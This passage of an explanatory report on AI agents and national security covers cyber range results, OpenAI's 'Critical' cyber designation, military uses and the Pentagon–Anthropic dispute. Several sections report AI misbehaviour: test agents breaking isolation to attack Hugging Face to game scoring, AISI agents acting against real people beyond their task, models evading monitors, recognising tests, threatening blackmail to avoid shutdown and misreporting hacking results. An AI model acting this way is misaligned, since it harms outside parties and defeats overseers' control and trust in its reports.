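| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
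| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

In an AISI test with safeguards switched off, a typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). GPT-6 Astra typically needed 42.6 hours and $429. At these prices, a criminal gang could afford to attack hundreds of companies if it could get a model without safeguards.

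*OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (The Jakarta Post, 2026) quotes AISI's description of the results as "a floor, not a ceiling". That is fair as a description of the models' skill, since better software around the model or a human helper could improve on it. But a real network could be harder to take over than Zero Energy, which had automated protection but no security staff to notice an intruder and respond. AISI also made a mistake in setting up Zero Energy, which let the models reach protected systems that should have been harder to get to. The test measured an attack by an intruder who is already inside the network but has no password.

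The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British agency that advises organizations on cyber defence, thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British companies' networks unaided. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Zero Energy may be more secure than many live networks. Still, the NCSC does not treat the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organization or evade a capable security team.

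The NCSC expects open-weight models to match Astra's hacking ability during 2027, because they trail the most advanced models by four to six months. Restricting the newest models would therefore delay the spread of this ability only briefly. American and British testers have already assessed the hacking skills of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Developers also can't easily leave hacking ability out of their models. AISI sees it as largely a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

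### OpenAI's "Critical" designation

Developers also grade the danger of their own models. In August 2026 OpenAI could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached "Critical", a level of cyber capability that none of its models had reached before. On 1 September, in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), it concluded that Astra had. A model qualifies under the company's rules if it meets either of two conditions:

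- It can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, critical real-world systems and build working attacks on them without human help.
- It can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because those flaws might have been in its training data, OpenAI also tested it on 20 others that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on these than GPT-5.6 Sol, and found two new flaws in the process. In assessments led by human experts, it also broke out of a hardened web browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system.

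An outside test had more mixed results. Irregular, a security company that worked with OpenAI on the evaluation, gave Astra 226 challenges on real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra found new flaws in products including a widely used database and a common browser. But it solved none of the hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Astra also solved a larger share of the challenges that Irregular had graded "hard" (39%) than of those graded "medium" (30%), so human expectations of difficulty are a poor guide to what a model can do.

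Whether Astra deserves the label therefore depends on what counts as hardened, and OpenAI decides that for itself. Zero Energy later provided some independent support for the second condition, since AISI gave the models only an objective. The designation is a much weaker basis for policy than AISI's tests, but it probably wasn't just advertising, since it led OpenAI to delay parts of Astra's development and restrict access to its most advanced cyber abilities.

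Defenders can use the same skill. OpenAI and Irregular are reporting the flaws Astra found so the makers can fix them. Even so, Rescorla (2026) judges in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* that attackers currently have the advantage and may keep it for some time.

### Attacks on real targets

In November 2025 Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, describing hackers who used its Claude models against about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Anthropic was highly confident that the Chinese state sponsored the group. It estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the work, while people stepped in for a few important decisions, such as whether to move from scouting a network to attacking it. The hackers succeeded in a small number of cases.

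This is the best public evidence that a state has used AI agents for espionage, but nearly all of it comes from one company. No outsider could see what the hackers asked Anthropic's model to do, and security researchers complained that Anthropic released too little technical detail for anyone to check its account. The 80 to 90% figure measures how much of the work the AI did, and the decisions left to humans may have required the most skill. Claude also sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work, or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the hackers had to check its results.

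More attacks followed in 2026. The Jakarta Post mentions separate AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. Engadget identifies the British department as the Department for Work and Pensions, some of whose online services were down for days. "AI-assisted" can mean anything from an agent running the whole operation to a person using a chatbot to write an email, so these reports don't establish how much AI helped the attackers.

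### The Hugging Face incident

The attack on Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July 2026 was unusual because nobody had ordered it. AI agents carried it out during an OpenAI hacking test in which they should have stayed isolated. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board OpenAI had not approved. About 700 joined the attack. METR thinks the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring worked.

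The incident has an advantage over AISI's ranges as evidence of capability because the victim was a real company. It also involved hundreds of agents working together, which tests of a single agent cannot measure. Its implications for control are alarming. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the company discovered that its own agents were probably responsible on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had made the attack public. An intelligence service that used such agents might attack a company or country that none of its officers had chosen.

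OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the attack. It later built a test of whether models would go after tempting but forbidden targets instead of doing the assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without those safeguards, tried to reach the targets in 56% of runs, and Astra never did.

The result is encouraging but hard to interpret. Rosen and Covino warn in *After Mythos* that models increasingly show awareness of being tested, and a model that recognizes a test may behave well only for that reason. Astra is also harder to monitor than its predecessor. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the model is less likely to write down incriminating reasoning, and it could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to.

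AISI, like OpenAI, lost control of a test. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute's agents took sustained action against real people, well beyond their task. AISI had given them internet access to imitate the tools of a real attacker. It paused its riskiest cyber tests and resumed most of its evaluations only around the start of October. If a specialist government body can make this mistake, a military unit with less experience of AI probably can too.

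### Biology

The main worry about AI in biology is that it might help an amateur make a pathogen. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) tested this in a real laboratory. The study randomly assigned 153 novices to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. Both groups attempted a series of tasks resembling part of the work of producing a virus. The series was completed by 5.2% of the novices with AI and 6.6% of those without it, a difference that was not statistically significant.

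This trial is better evidence about human helpers than a written quiz, but it is weak evidence that AI makes no difference. Only four people in one group and five in the other succeeded, so a rough 95% confidence interval runs from AI lowering the completion rate by about 9 percentage points to raising it by about 6, enough to roughly double it. The group with AI did slightly better on four of the five separate tasks, though chance could explain this.

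The trial used models from mid-2025, and later ones may be more helpful. It also measured how well a chatbot advises a person, so it provides little evidence about agents that could plan experiments or operate laboratory equipment themselves. The evidence for a serious danger remains much weaker in biology than in cyber.

### Intelligence, planning and military operations

Public evidence about military use comes mostly from exercises, brief official statements and anonymous sources. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) examines how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used a system called Maven to combine sensor data and find targets. The corps itself believed that about 20 people could now do targeting work that had taken some 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. This comparison shows how much labour AI might save in intelligence work, but any such saving cannot be credited to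 frontier agents, because Maven at the time relied largely on image recognition and older software.

At least one experiment has directly compared AI with people at military planning. In a 2025 US Air Force test, AI tools produced ten possible plans in about eight seconds, while human staff took about 16 minutes to produce three. A Space Force general gave these figures on the record, and the trade publication Breaking Defense reported them that September. He added that some of the AI's plans were not workable. The speed is much less useful if officers must check every plan for errors, and they might skip the check in a fast-moving battle. The experiment fits METR's finding that AI does worse where success requires judgement.

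The best-known reports of AI use in real operations rest on unnamed sources. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2026 that the US military had used Claude in the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The public does not know what the model did. It may have helped plan the raid or only summarized documents. The newspaper later reported that US Central Command was using Claude during the strikes on Iran to assess intelligence, identify targets and simulate battles.

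Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, confirmed part of this in March, when he said publicly that his forces used advanced AI tools to sort through large amounts of data and that people made the final decisions on what to shoot. He did not say which models they used or how much autonomy the tools had. Together, these accounts make it likely that US forces have used frontier AI in combat operations. They don't show that agents acted with little human direction, or that the operations would have gone worse without them.

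Agents may be better suited to logistics than to targeting, because planners can measure fuel use and delivery times. But strong public evidence is lacking, and an agent that keeps a fleet supplied is still hypothetical.

| Domain | Best public evidence | Who measured or reported it | Test or real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long software tasks | Horizon of 16 hours or more for an early Claude Mythos Preview | METR | Test |
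| Taking over networks | GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in 12 of 12 runs | AISI | Test, with no human defenders |
| Finding unknown flaws | GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges | Irregular, working with OpenAI | Test on real products |
| Espionage | Campaign against about 30 organizations, with a few successes | Anthropic | Real use |
| Unordered attack | About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face | METR and OpenAI | Test that became a real attack |
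| Biology | 5.2% of novices succeeded with AI, 6.6% without | Hong and colleagues | Test in a real laboratory |
| Military planning | Ten plans in about eight seconds, not all workable | US Air Force experiment, reported by Breaking Defense | Test |
| Intelligence and targeting | Claude in operations in Venezuela and Iran | The Wall Street Journal, from unnamed sources | Real use, exact role unknown |
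| Logistics | No strong public evidence | None | Neither |

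## Could agents soon become a significant national security capability?

An agent that can take over a well-protected network in a test may still add little to a country's power if it needs constant supervision, or if every rival has an equally good one within weeks. The argument that agents will soon matter greatly to national security therefore depends on several premises about how agencies could use them, some with much better support than others.

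### Three levels of significance

At the lowest level, agents are a useful but not essential tool that saves an agency time or money on work it already does, such as translating intercepted emails. A major operational advantage lets one side win fights it would otherwise lose, or attempt operations it would otherwise rule out, until its opponent adapts. An air force would have such an advantage if its agents could shut down an enemy's radar network on the first night of a war. A decisive shift in power changes which countries can conquer or coerce which others. Agents would cause such a shift if they could stop a nuclear-armed state from retaliating.

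### Longer tasks and more copies

The argument's first premise, that agents will handle longer and longer tasks, is also its best supported. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models completed hour-long software tasks less than 5% of the time in late 2023 and more than 40% of the time two years later. The time horizons METR estimates for models have since grown too long for its tests to measure reliably.

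The length of the tasks an agent can complete depends partly on how much its user spends. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a study by Lyptus Research, which gave OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex different budgets of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. The model's time horizon for hacking was 3.1 hours with two million tokens and 10.5 hours with ten million. A government with plenty of computers can therefore use the same model for longer tasks than a poorer user can. But the trend may not extend to work that a computer cannot score, such as recruiting an informant.

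Agencies must also be able to run agents in large numbers. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, asked a Senate subcommittee to imagine an AI company announcing a model equivalent to a million programmers, each as capable as the top 1% of human programmers. Mitre directs work on global risks at RAND, a research organization that often advises the US government.

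His million programmers are hypothetical, but copying agents is clearly possible. Training a second human hacker takes as long as training the first, whereas running a second copy of an agent only takes more computers. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber* puts the cost of a long run on a simulated network at about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. A million such runs would cost about $85 million, roughly the price of a fighter jet, if anyone had enough computers available. The attack on Hugging Face showed that hundreds of agents can work together. Still, copies of one model share the same training and blind spots, so a million copies are closer to one programmer making a million attempts than to a million different programmers.

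### Which security work can agents do?

Another premise is that much security work consists of tasks that agents can do. *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, points to intelligence analysis, operational planning and decision support. All three involve making sense of large amounts of data under time pressure, which suits AI. But the paper adds that many national security uses have little or no tolerance for errors, so it matters a great deal what happens when an agent fails.

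Suppose an agent succeeds in 60% of its attempts, and that each attempt is independent, meaning that the result of one does not affect the others. In ten attempts,

chance of at least one success = 1 − 0.4^10 = 99.99%

chance that all ten succeed = 0.6^10 = 0.6%

Searching for software flaws is close to the first case. A hacker usually needs only one way in, and a failed attempt uses only a little computer time. The hacker can search a private copy of the software without the target noticing, and can check automatically whether an attack works. An agent that fails four times in ten is therefore still very good at this job.

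Command decisions are close to the second case. An officer in charge of an air-defence battery may have to decide ten times in a night whether an approaching aircraft is hostile, and one mistake can kill people on his own side. CNAS recounts that American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 in 2003, killing three allied service members. An agent would have to be right 99.9% of the time to have a 99% chance of getting all ten decisions right.

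Running the agent ten times on the same decision would not help much. It would give about six right answers and four wrong ones, and the officer would not know which were right. Even a majority vote on a yes-or-no question, with a coin toss to settle ties, would be right only about 73% of the time.

Much other work lies between these extremes. If an agent drafts a translation or flags ships in satellite photographs, an analyst can catch many of its errors with modest effort. An assessment of what a foreign leader intends is harder to check, because the analyst may not learn for years, if ever, that it was wrong.

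### Why real attempts are not independent

The 99.99% figure is too optimistic because an agent that fails a task once often keeps failing it, as GPT-5 did in METR's tests. All three rows below assume that a single attempt succeeds 60% of the time.

| Assumption | At least one success in ten | All ten succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts are independent | 99.99% | 0.6% |
| A quarter of targets are immune, and the agent succeeds 80% of the time against the rest | 75% | 8% |
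| The agent always succeeds or always fails against a given target | 60% | 60% |

If a quarter of targets have no weakness that the agent can find, a thousand attempts are hardly better than ten. Attempts on a live network also affect each other because a failed one may alert the defenders. If half of all failures set off an alarm that ends the operation, the chance of ever getting in is only 75%, even if the attempts are otherwise independent.

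Shared causes make it more likely that all ten attempts succeed, but they also make failures more likely to happen together. If a hundred batteries used copies of one agent, all of them might misread the same signal. CNAS warns that if one model dominated national security work, it would be a single point of failure, and recommends that agencies handling sensitive work consider buying from at least two independent developers. This would help only if the developers' models make different mistakes, and models trained on similar data may not.

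### Slow adoption

Agencies would also have to adopt agents quickly. Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) disagree about how likely quick adoption is in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of essays from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. The essays are about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual tasks, though the contributors' definitions vary.

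The political scientist James Fearon, the most sceptical of the essayists on military power, expects long delays. Even if AI worked out how to make swarms of drones fight extremely well, somebody would still have to build the factories, and the armed forces would have to make thousands of decisions about training, supply and command. The people involved want different things and often keep what they know to themselves, and better ideas from AI do not remove any of these obstacles.

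Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, accepts that procurement rules, caution and a preference for human control may slow adoption, but he thinks competition will eventually make such delays intolerable. In its January 2026 AI strategy, quoted by CNAS, the Department of War already argues that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The strategy shows what leaders want, but the department's staff may not be able to deliver it.

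Slow adoption could also change who benefits. Mitre argues from the history of military innovation that the ability to adopt a technology matters more than making the breakthrough first. The United States could have the best AI companies and still gain less from agents than a rival whose armed forces reorganized faster.

The objection is weakest for hacking. A cyber unit already works on computers and could start using a new agent within weeks, while a supply command would have to rebuild its procedures and an army would need new equipment. Hacking is also where agents have done best in tests, which strengthens the case for their importance. But Fearon suspects that the largest military effects will come from making the arms industry more efficient, which would take much longer.

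### How long does a lead last?

Finally, the side with better agents must keep its lead long enough to matter. The best public evidence of how long a lead lasts is the gap between closed models, which only their developers control, and open-weight ones. Researchers usually measure this gap by counting the months between the release of an open-weight model and that of the earlier closed model it matches.

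AISI tested two Chinese open-weight models in the summer of 2026. On short hacking tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. On simulated networks, it matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. In 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. These results are compatible with those of CAISI, the US government's testing body, which found that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest hacking ability of any open-weight model at its release but was significantly weaker than the best closed American models.

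In May 2026, the research organization Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight models had been about four months behind since January on its index of general capability. A later study of hacking ability, listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, put the gap at six to seven months.

| Study | Ability | How far open-weight models were behind |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, internal tests in 2025 | Hacking | 6–10 months |
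| Lyptus Research, 2026 | Hacking | 5.7 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | 4 months |
| AISI, summer 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |

Some of these figures may be too low. Epoch's four-month gap corresponded to eight points on its index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. The LessWrong forum post *How far behind are open models* compared public and private tests and concluded that public tests may understate the gap by almost a factor of two. AISI cautions that its results do not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

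Even so, a lead of a few months seems short for a supposed turning point in world power. One reply is that the leader keeps improving too. If time horizons for hacking double every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February, a country that stays four to seven months ahead will always have agents that handle tasks 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as its rivals' agents can, even though each particular ability spreads quickly.

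Such a short lead favours operations that are quick and hard to reverse. A hacking campaign can start and finish within six months, so the lead may be enough to steal plans or plant software for later use. Building a fleet takes many years, so everyone will have the agent that designed it by the time the first ship sails.

The gap between open and closed models is also an imperfect guide to the gap between countries. A rival state might steal a closed model, and Brundage doubts that the leading companies can yet stop the most capable foreign spies. He expects the main limit on such states to be computing power for adapting and running AI systems. If so, a lead in the number of agents a country can run may last longer than a lead in the models themselves.

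Cheap models reduce that advantage too. AISI's long run cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so a user could buy about 70 DeepSeek runs for the price of one Opus 4.6 run. But extra runs help little if every copy gets stuck at the same place. On the 32-step range The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled.

### Defenders can use the same agents

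If agents can find a flaw in software, its owner can use them to find and repair it before an attacker does. Repeating the search also helps the owner. Suppose a program has ten flaws, and each search has a 60% chance of finding any given one. A single search finds all ten only 0.6% of the time, but ten independent searches together find them all 99.9% of the time. AISI describes the months before open-weight models catch up as time for defenders to prepare.

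After finding a flaw, defenders must still write a fix, test it and get it onto every machine, and a published fix shows attackers where the flaw was. To test this risk, Epoch's researchers gave GLM-5.3, a newer open-weight model, security fixes for Firefox that were public but had not yet reached users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. A browser maker can respond by sending out updates faster, but a hospital that runs old equipment or a power company that cannot shut down to install an update has fewer options.

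Fearon guesses that improved surveillance and targeting will favour defenders in a ground war, because attackers have to cross open ground and expose themselves. He also thinks cyber weapons could make both sides less willing to attack, since neither could be sure its own systems would work. He takes one exception seriously. If a country's agents could clear its own networks of intruders while disabling the enemy's communications, its conventional forces could gain a large advantage for a time, though he does not know whether this is realistic.

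### Agents that pursue the wrong goal

CNAS expects lack of trust to replace lack of skill as the main limit on military AI. It is concerned about misalignment, where a system pursues a goal its makers did not intend. An unreliable agent usually gets better as its abilities improve, but a misaligned one may get worse. If a targeting system has learned to look for the wrong things, for example, a more capable version will find more of them. A misaligned agent can also resist correction, and its mistakes can build on one another because they all serve the same goal.

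Testing may not reveal the problem. In one experiment CNAS describes, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a course. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and kept going right. It had learned a rule that happened to work throughout training. War is full of unfamiliar situations, and opponents deliberately create more, so a hidden fault like this may well appear there first.

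More capable models may also recognize when they are being tested. In some assessments of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the model indicated more than 80% of the time that someone might be testing it, compared with less than 10% for its predecessor. When Anthropic suppressed the parts of the model associated with this awareness, the model misbehaved more often. In another Anthropic experiment, models threatened to reveal an executive's affair to avoid being shut down. CNAS concedes that critics had good reason to call such scenarios unrealistic. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face four months after the paper came out, and that attack is much stronger evidence.

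Agencies can respond by limiting what an agent can see and do, and by having people or another company's model check its work. Developers have also made some newer models both more capable and better behaved. But restrictions make agents less useful, because an agent can analyse intelligence better if it can read more files, and plan operations better if it is connected to command systems. Military work also requires secrecy, deception and sometimes killing, which developers have mostly trained their models to avoid. Training a model to deceive enemies but never its own commanders is harder than training it not to deceive anyone.

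CNAS worries most about hacking and AI development. A model with strong hacking skills might copy itself to outside computers, where its operators could no longer switch it off. One that helps develop other AI systems might pass its faults on to its successors. These risks affect how significant agents can become, because agents are most valuable in the work where misalignment would be hardest to undo.

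### RAND's five problems

Mitre told the Senate in March 2025 that the arrival of AGI was uncertain but plausible enough to plan for. He named five "hard national security problems" that it could cause:

1. AGI might suddenly provide a wonder weapon, such as a cyberattack so complete that the victim could not hit back in kind.
2. It might change the balance of power more broadly, for example by making it easier to find hidden forces or by favouring large numbers of cheap weapons over a few precise ones.
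3. It might teach people without expertise how to make dangerous weapons, including computer viruses, and agents could carry out some of the work.
4. It might act as an independent power that nobody controls and that resists attempts to switch it off.
5. The race to build it might make countries less secure even before anyone succeeds.

Today's agents have made some of these problems more pressing than others. The Firefox result suggests that expertise is becoming less of a barrier to hacking, though the evidence that the same is true of biological weapons remains weak. OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face were far from an independent power, but they broke into a company that nobody had told them to attack. No public evidence suggests that agents are close to providing a wonder weapon or changing the balance of power, the problems that would involve a decisive shift.

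The list is most useful for guiding preparation. Mitre also advised the government to let military operators experiment with the technology, and to plan for a loss of control or an unexpected Chinese lead. Both recommendations seem sensible even if AGI is decades away.

### The sceptic and the believer

Fearon thinks the wonder weapon and the shift in the balance of power are too unlikely to justify an intense arms race or a first strike, mainly because of nuclear deterrence. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it fairly safe from invasion. AGI could make a rival much richer and better armed, but the rival still could not invade without risking its own cities.

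To escape this, a country would have to destroy all its enemy's nuclear weapons at once or stop every one from arriving. A disarming strike would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores, and nobody could rehearse it under real conditions. If such a strike had a thousand independent steps and each had a 99.9% chance of working, the chance of them all working would be only 37%. The defender could also add decoys, or smuggle bombs into the attacker's country instead of using missiles.

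Brundage is far more impressed by the pace of progress. He predicts that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. He expects competitive pressure to push armed forces to automate, and warns of a "flash war", in which automated systems on both sides react to each other before people can intervene. The idea is modeled on the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010.

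The two essays conflict less than their tone suggests. Brundage predicts what AI will be able to do, while Fearon discusses what military power would follow and says his argument depends little on when AGI arrives. Brundage also does not expect the United States to keep a long lead, and both worry that AI will help small groups carry out biological attacks. They disagree mainly about urgency. Fearon thinks nuclear states will have time to repair any weakness in their deterrents, while Brundage thinks AI could change the strategic situation within weeks or months.

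Fearon has the better argument about conquest, because a disarming strike against a nuclear power leaves almost no room for error. But most countries have no nuclear weapons, and he accepts that AI could help an attacker take territory from them. An operational advantage too small to defeat a nuclear power could still be decisive against a smaller neighbour. Azerbaijan's early use of drones, for example, helped it conquer Nagorno-Karabakh.

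### Forecasts and the present evidence

Expert forecasts differ enormously. Sarah Kreps, whose essay opens the RAND and Perry World House debate, assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away, though she thinks systems with some of its abilities may arrive sooner. Her forecast differs from Brundage's partly because the two use different definitions. He leaves out robotics and counts tasks that people do on computers, while she means a system that can reason, learn and plan across many fields under uncertainty.

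Brundage's record so far is mixed. He expected AI to transform cybersecurity and make biological attacks dramatically easier by the end of 2025. The biggest jump in hacking ability came a few months later, in April 2026. The laboratory trial with novices, which used models from mid-2025, found no clear benefit from AI. His forecast for 2027 may also prove early, but a delay of a year or two would not help an agency that had planned for Kreps's dates.

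None of these is a forecast of military power, which also depends on adoption and on what rivals do. The evidence so far clearly supports treating agents as a useful tool. It supports a stronger claim in hacking, where agents could probably provide a major operational advantage against poorly defended networks now, and perhaps against better-defended ones within a year or two, although no public record shows them changing the outcome of a war. In intelligence analysis and military planning, a major advantage is plausible but still a prediction. The case for a decisive shift is much weaker, especially against nuclear-armed states.

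A test in which agents repeatedly beat a skilled human security team would strengthen the case that they offer a major advantage. The case for a decisive shift would require much stronger evidence, such as evidence that agents could reliably disable several separate military systems at once and that the victim could not repair them in time. Governments that found such evidence would probably classify it.

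## How does the government obtain frontier AI for defence, and on whose terms?

The US government doesn't build frontier models, so its armed forces have to get AI agents from private companies. In 2026 this led to a bitter dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic over who decides what a model may do in war. Two federal courts have since reached opposite conclusions about the Pentagon's response.

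### The first contracts

In October 2024 President Biden signed a national security memorandum on AI. Its full title, listed in AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI*, refers both to harnessing AI for national security and to fostering AI's safety and trustworthiness. An accompanying framework prohibited some uses, such as removing people from decisions to launch nuclear weapons.

Defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude that year, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In March 2025 the Pentagon started using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security users, through other companies' platforms. Anthropic also obtained a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

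In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office gave Anthropic a two-year agreement, worth up to $200 million, to integrate AI across the department. The office announced agreements with the same ceiling for Google, OpenAI and xAI, and said it wanted the four companies to develop agents for a variety of military missions. The companies may have received much less than the ceiling.

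Anthropic later told the court that it expected its 2026 revenue to fall by "multiple billions of dollars" if it could no longer do business with federal agencies or defence contractors. That is far more than the full $200 million, so the Pentagon's power over a frontier company comes less from its own purchases than from its influence over the company's other customers.

### The two uses Anthropic refused

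Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were looser than those for ordinary customers. They allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, for example, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and make Claude available "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on mass surveillance and autonomous warfare.

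Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. He thought Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could kill people. He objected to surveillance because he thought existing law did not anticipate what AI makes possible. For example, an agency might lawfully buy more phone location records than its analysts could read, and could then use a model to compile a file on each person in a city.

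The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement, according to the radio station WFMD. If that was true, Anthropic's restrictions would have blocked little that the department wanted to do, and the two sides were mainly fighting over authority. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, had already ordered in January 2026 that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause.

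Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said he had many other vendors who had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept his terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, meaning a supplier that endangers government systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Anthropic is a danger and the second that it is indispensable.

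Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Department of War. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon.

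### Two laws on supply-chain risk

On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic under two procurement laws. Both allow the Pentagon to exclude a supplier from sensitive work, but they define the risk differently.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Feared conduct | Sabotage, malicious additions or other subversion | Sabotage, unwanted functions, extracting data or other manipulation |
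| Court | Northern District of California | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling in 2026 | Unlawful (27 August) | Lawful, by two votes to one (25 September) |
| Status in November 2026 | Blocked by a permanent injunction | In force |

The government's reasons came from a four-page memorandum that Michael wrote after Hegseth announced the designation. He warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. He also complained that the company had become "increasingly hostile" in the press.

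During the litigation, the government eventually dropped its claim that Anthropic might shut Claude down in wartime and argued instead that the company might poison a future version. A Claude model on a Pentagon system is a fixed copy. Anthropic cannot alter it, switch it off or see what users ask it. An update replaces the copy with a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before use.

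Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, noted that the government had not explained why its own tests would miss such tampering. The government's argument on this point is stronger than its memorandum made it appear. Some models can tell when they are being tested, so a developer could perhaps train one to pass every test and then refuse an order in a rare situation. But the same risk applies to every developer's models, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

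### Why the courts disagreed

Lin ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a chance to respond beforehand. She also found that § 3252 did not allow Hegseth to forbid contractors from doing unrelated business with the company. Her best evidence of the government's motives is an email Michael sent to Amodei on 4 March, the day after the formal designation, saying they were "very close" to a contract. It is hard to see why he would have wanted one if he believed Anthropic might sabotage its own models.

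Lin ruled only partly in Anthropic's favour. She rejected the claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she cleared several agencies, including Commerce and NASA, that had not made final decisions to drop Claude. She also stressed that the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

The D.C. Circuit had been more sympathetic to the government from the start. In April it refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. In a passage quoted by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, it weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the supply of AI during an active military conflict.

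In September Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, upheld the designation. Much of his opinion depends on how he interprets the word "manipulate". Anthropic deliberately trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, so in his view the company manipulates how Claude works. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) quotes him calling this a "certainty", though he accepted that the company acted with "noble intentions". The law he was applying doesn't mention an adversary, so he concluded that it doesn't require a bad motive.

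The wording of the two laws supports Katsas. Congress wrote "adversary" in one and "any person" in the other, and courts usually assume that such differences are intentional. But his reading is broad, because every frontier developer trains its models to refuse some requests. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) objects that the court relied on a dictionary for key points when Congress's own statements described a different kind of threat.

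In a dissent quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson similarly argued that the ruling leaves a contractor to "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". She thought Congress had meant to stop threats such as foreign sabotage, whereas Anthropic had built its restrictions openly.

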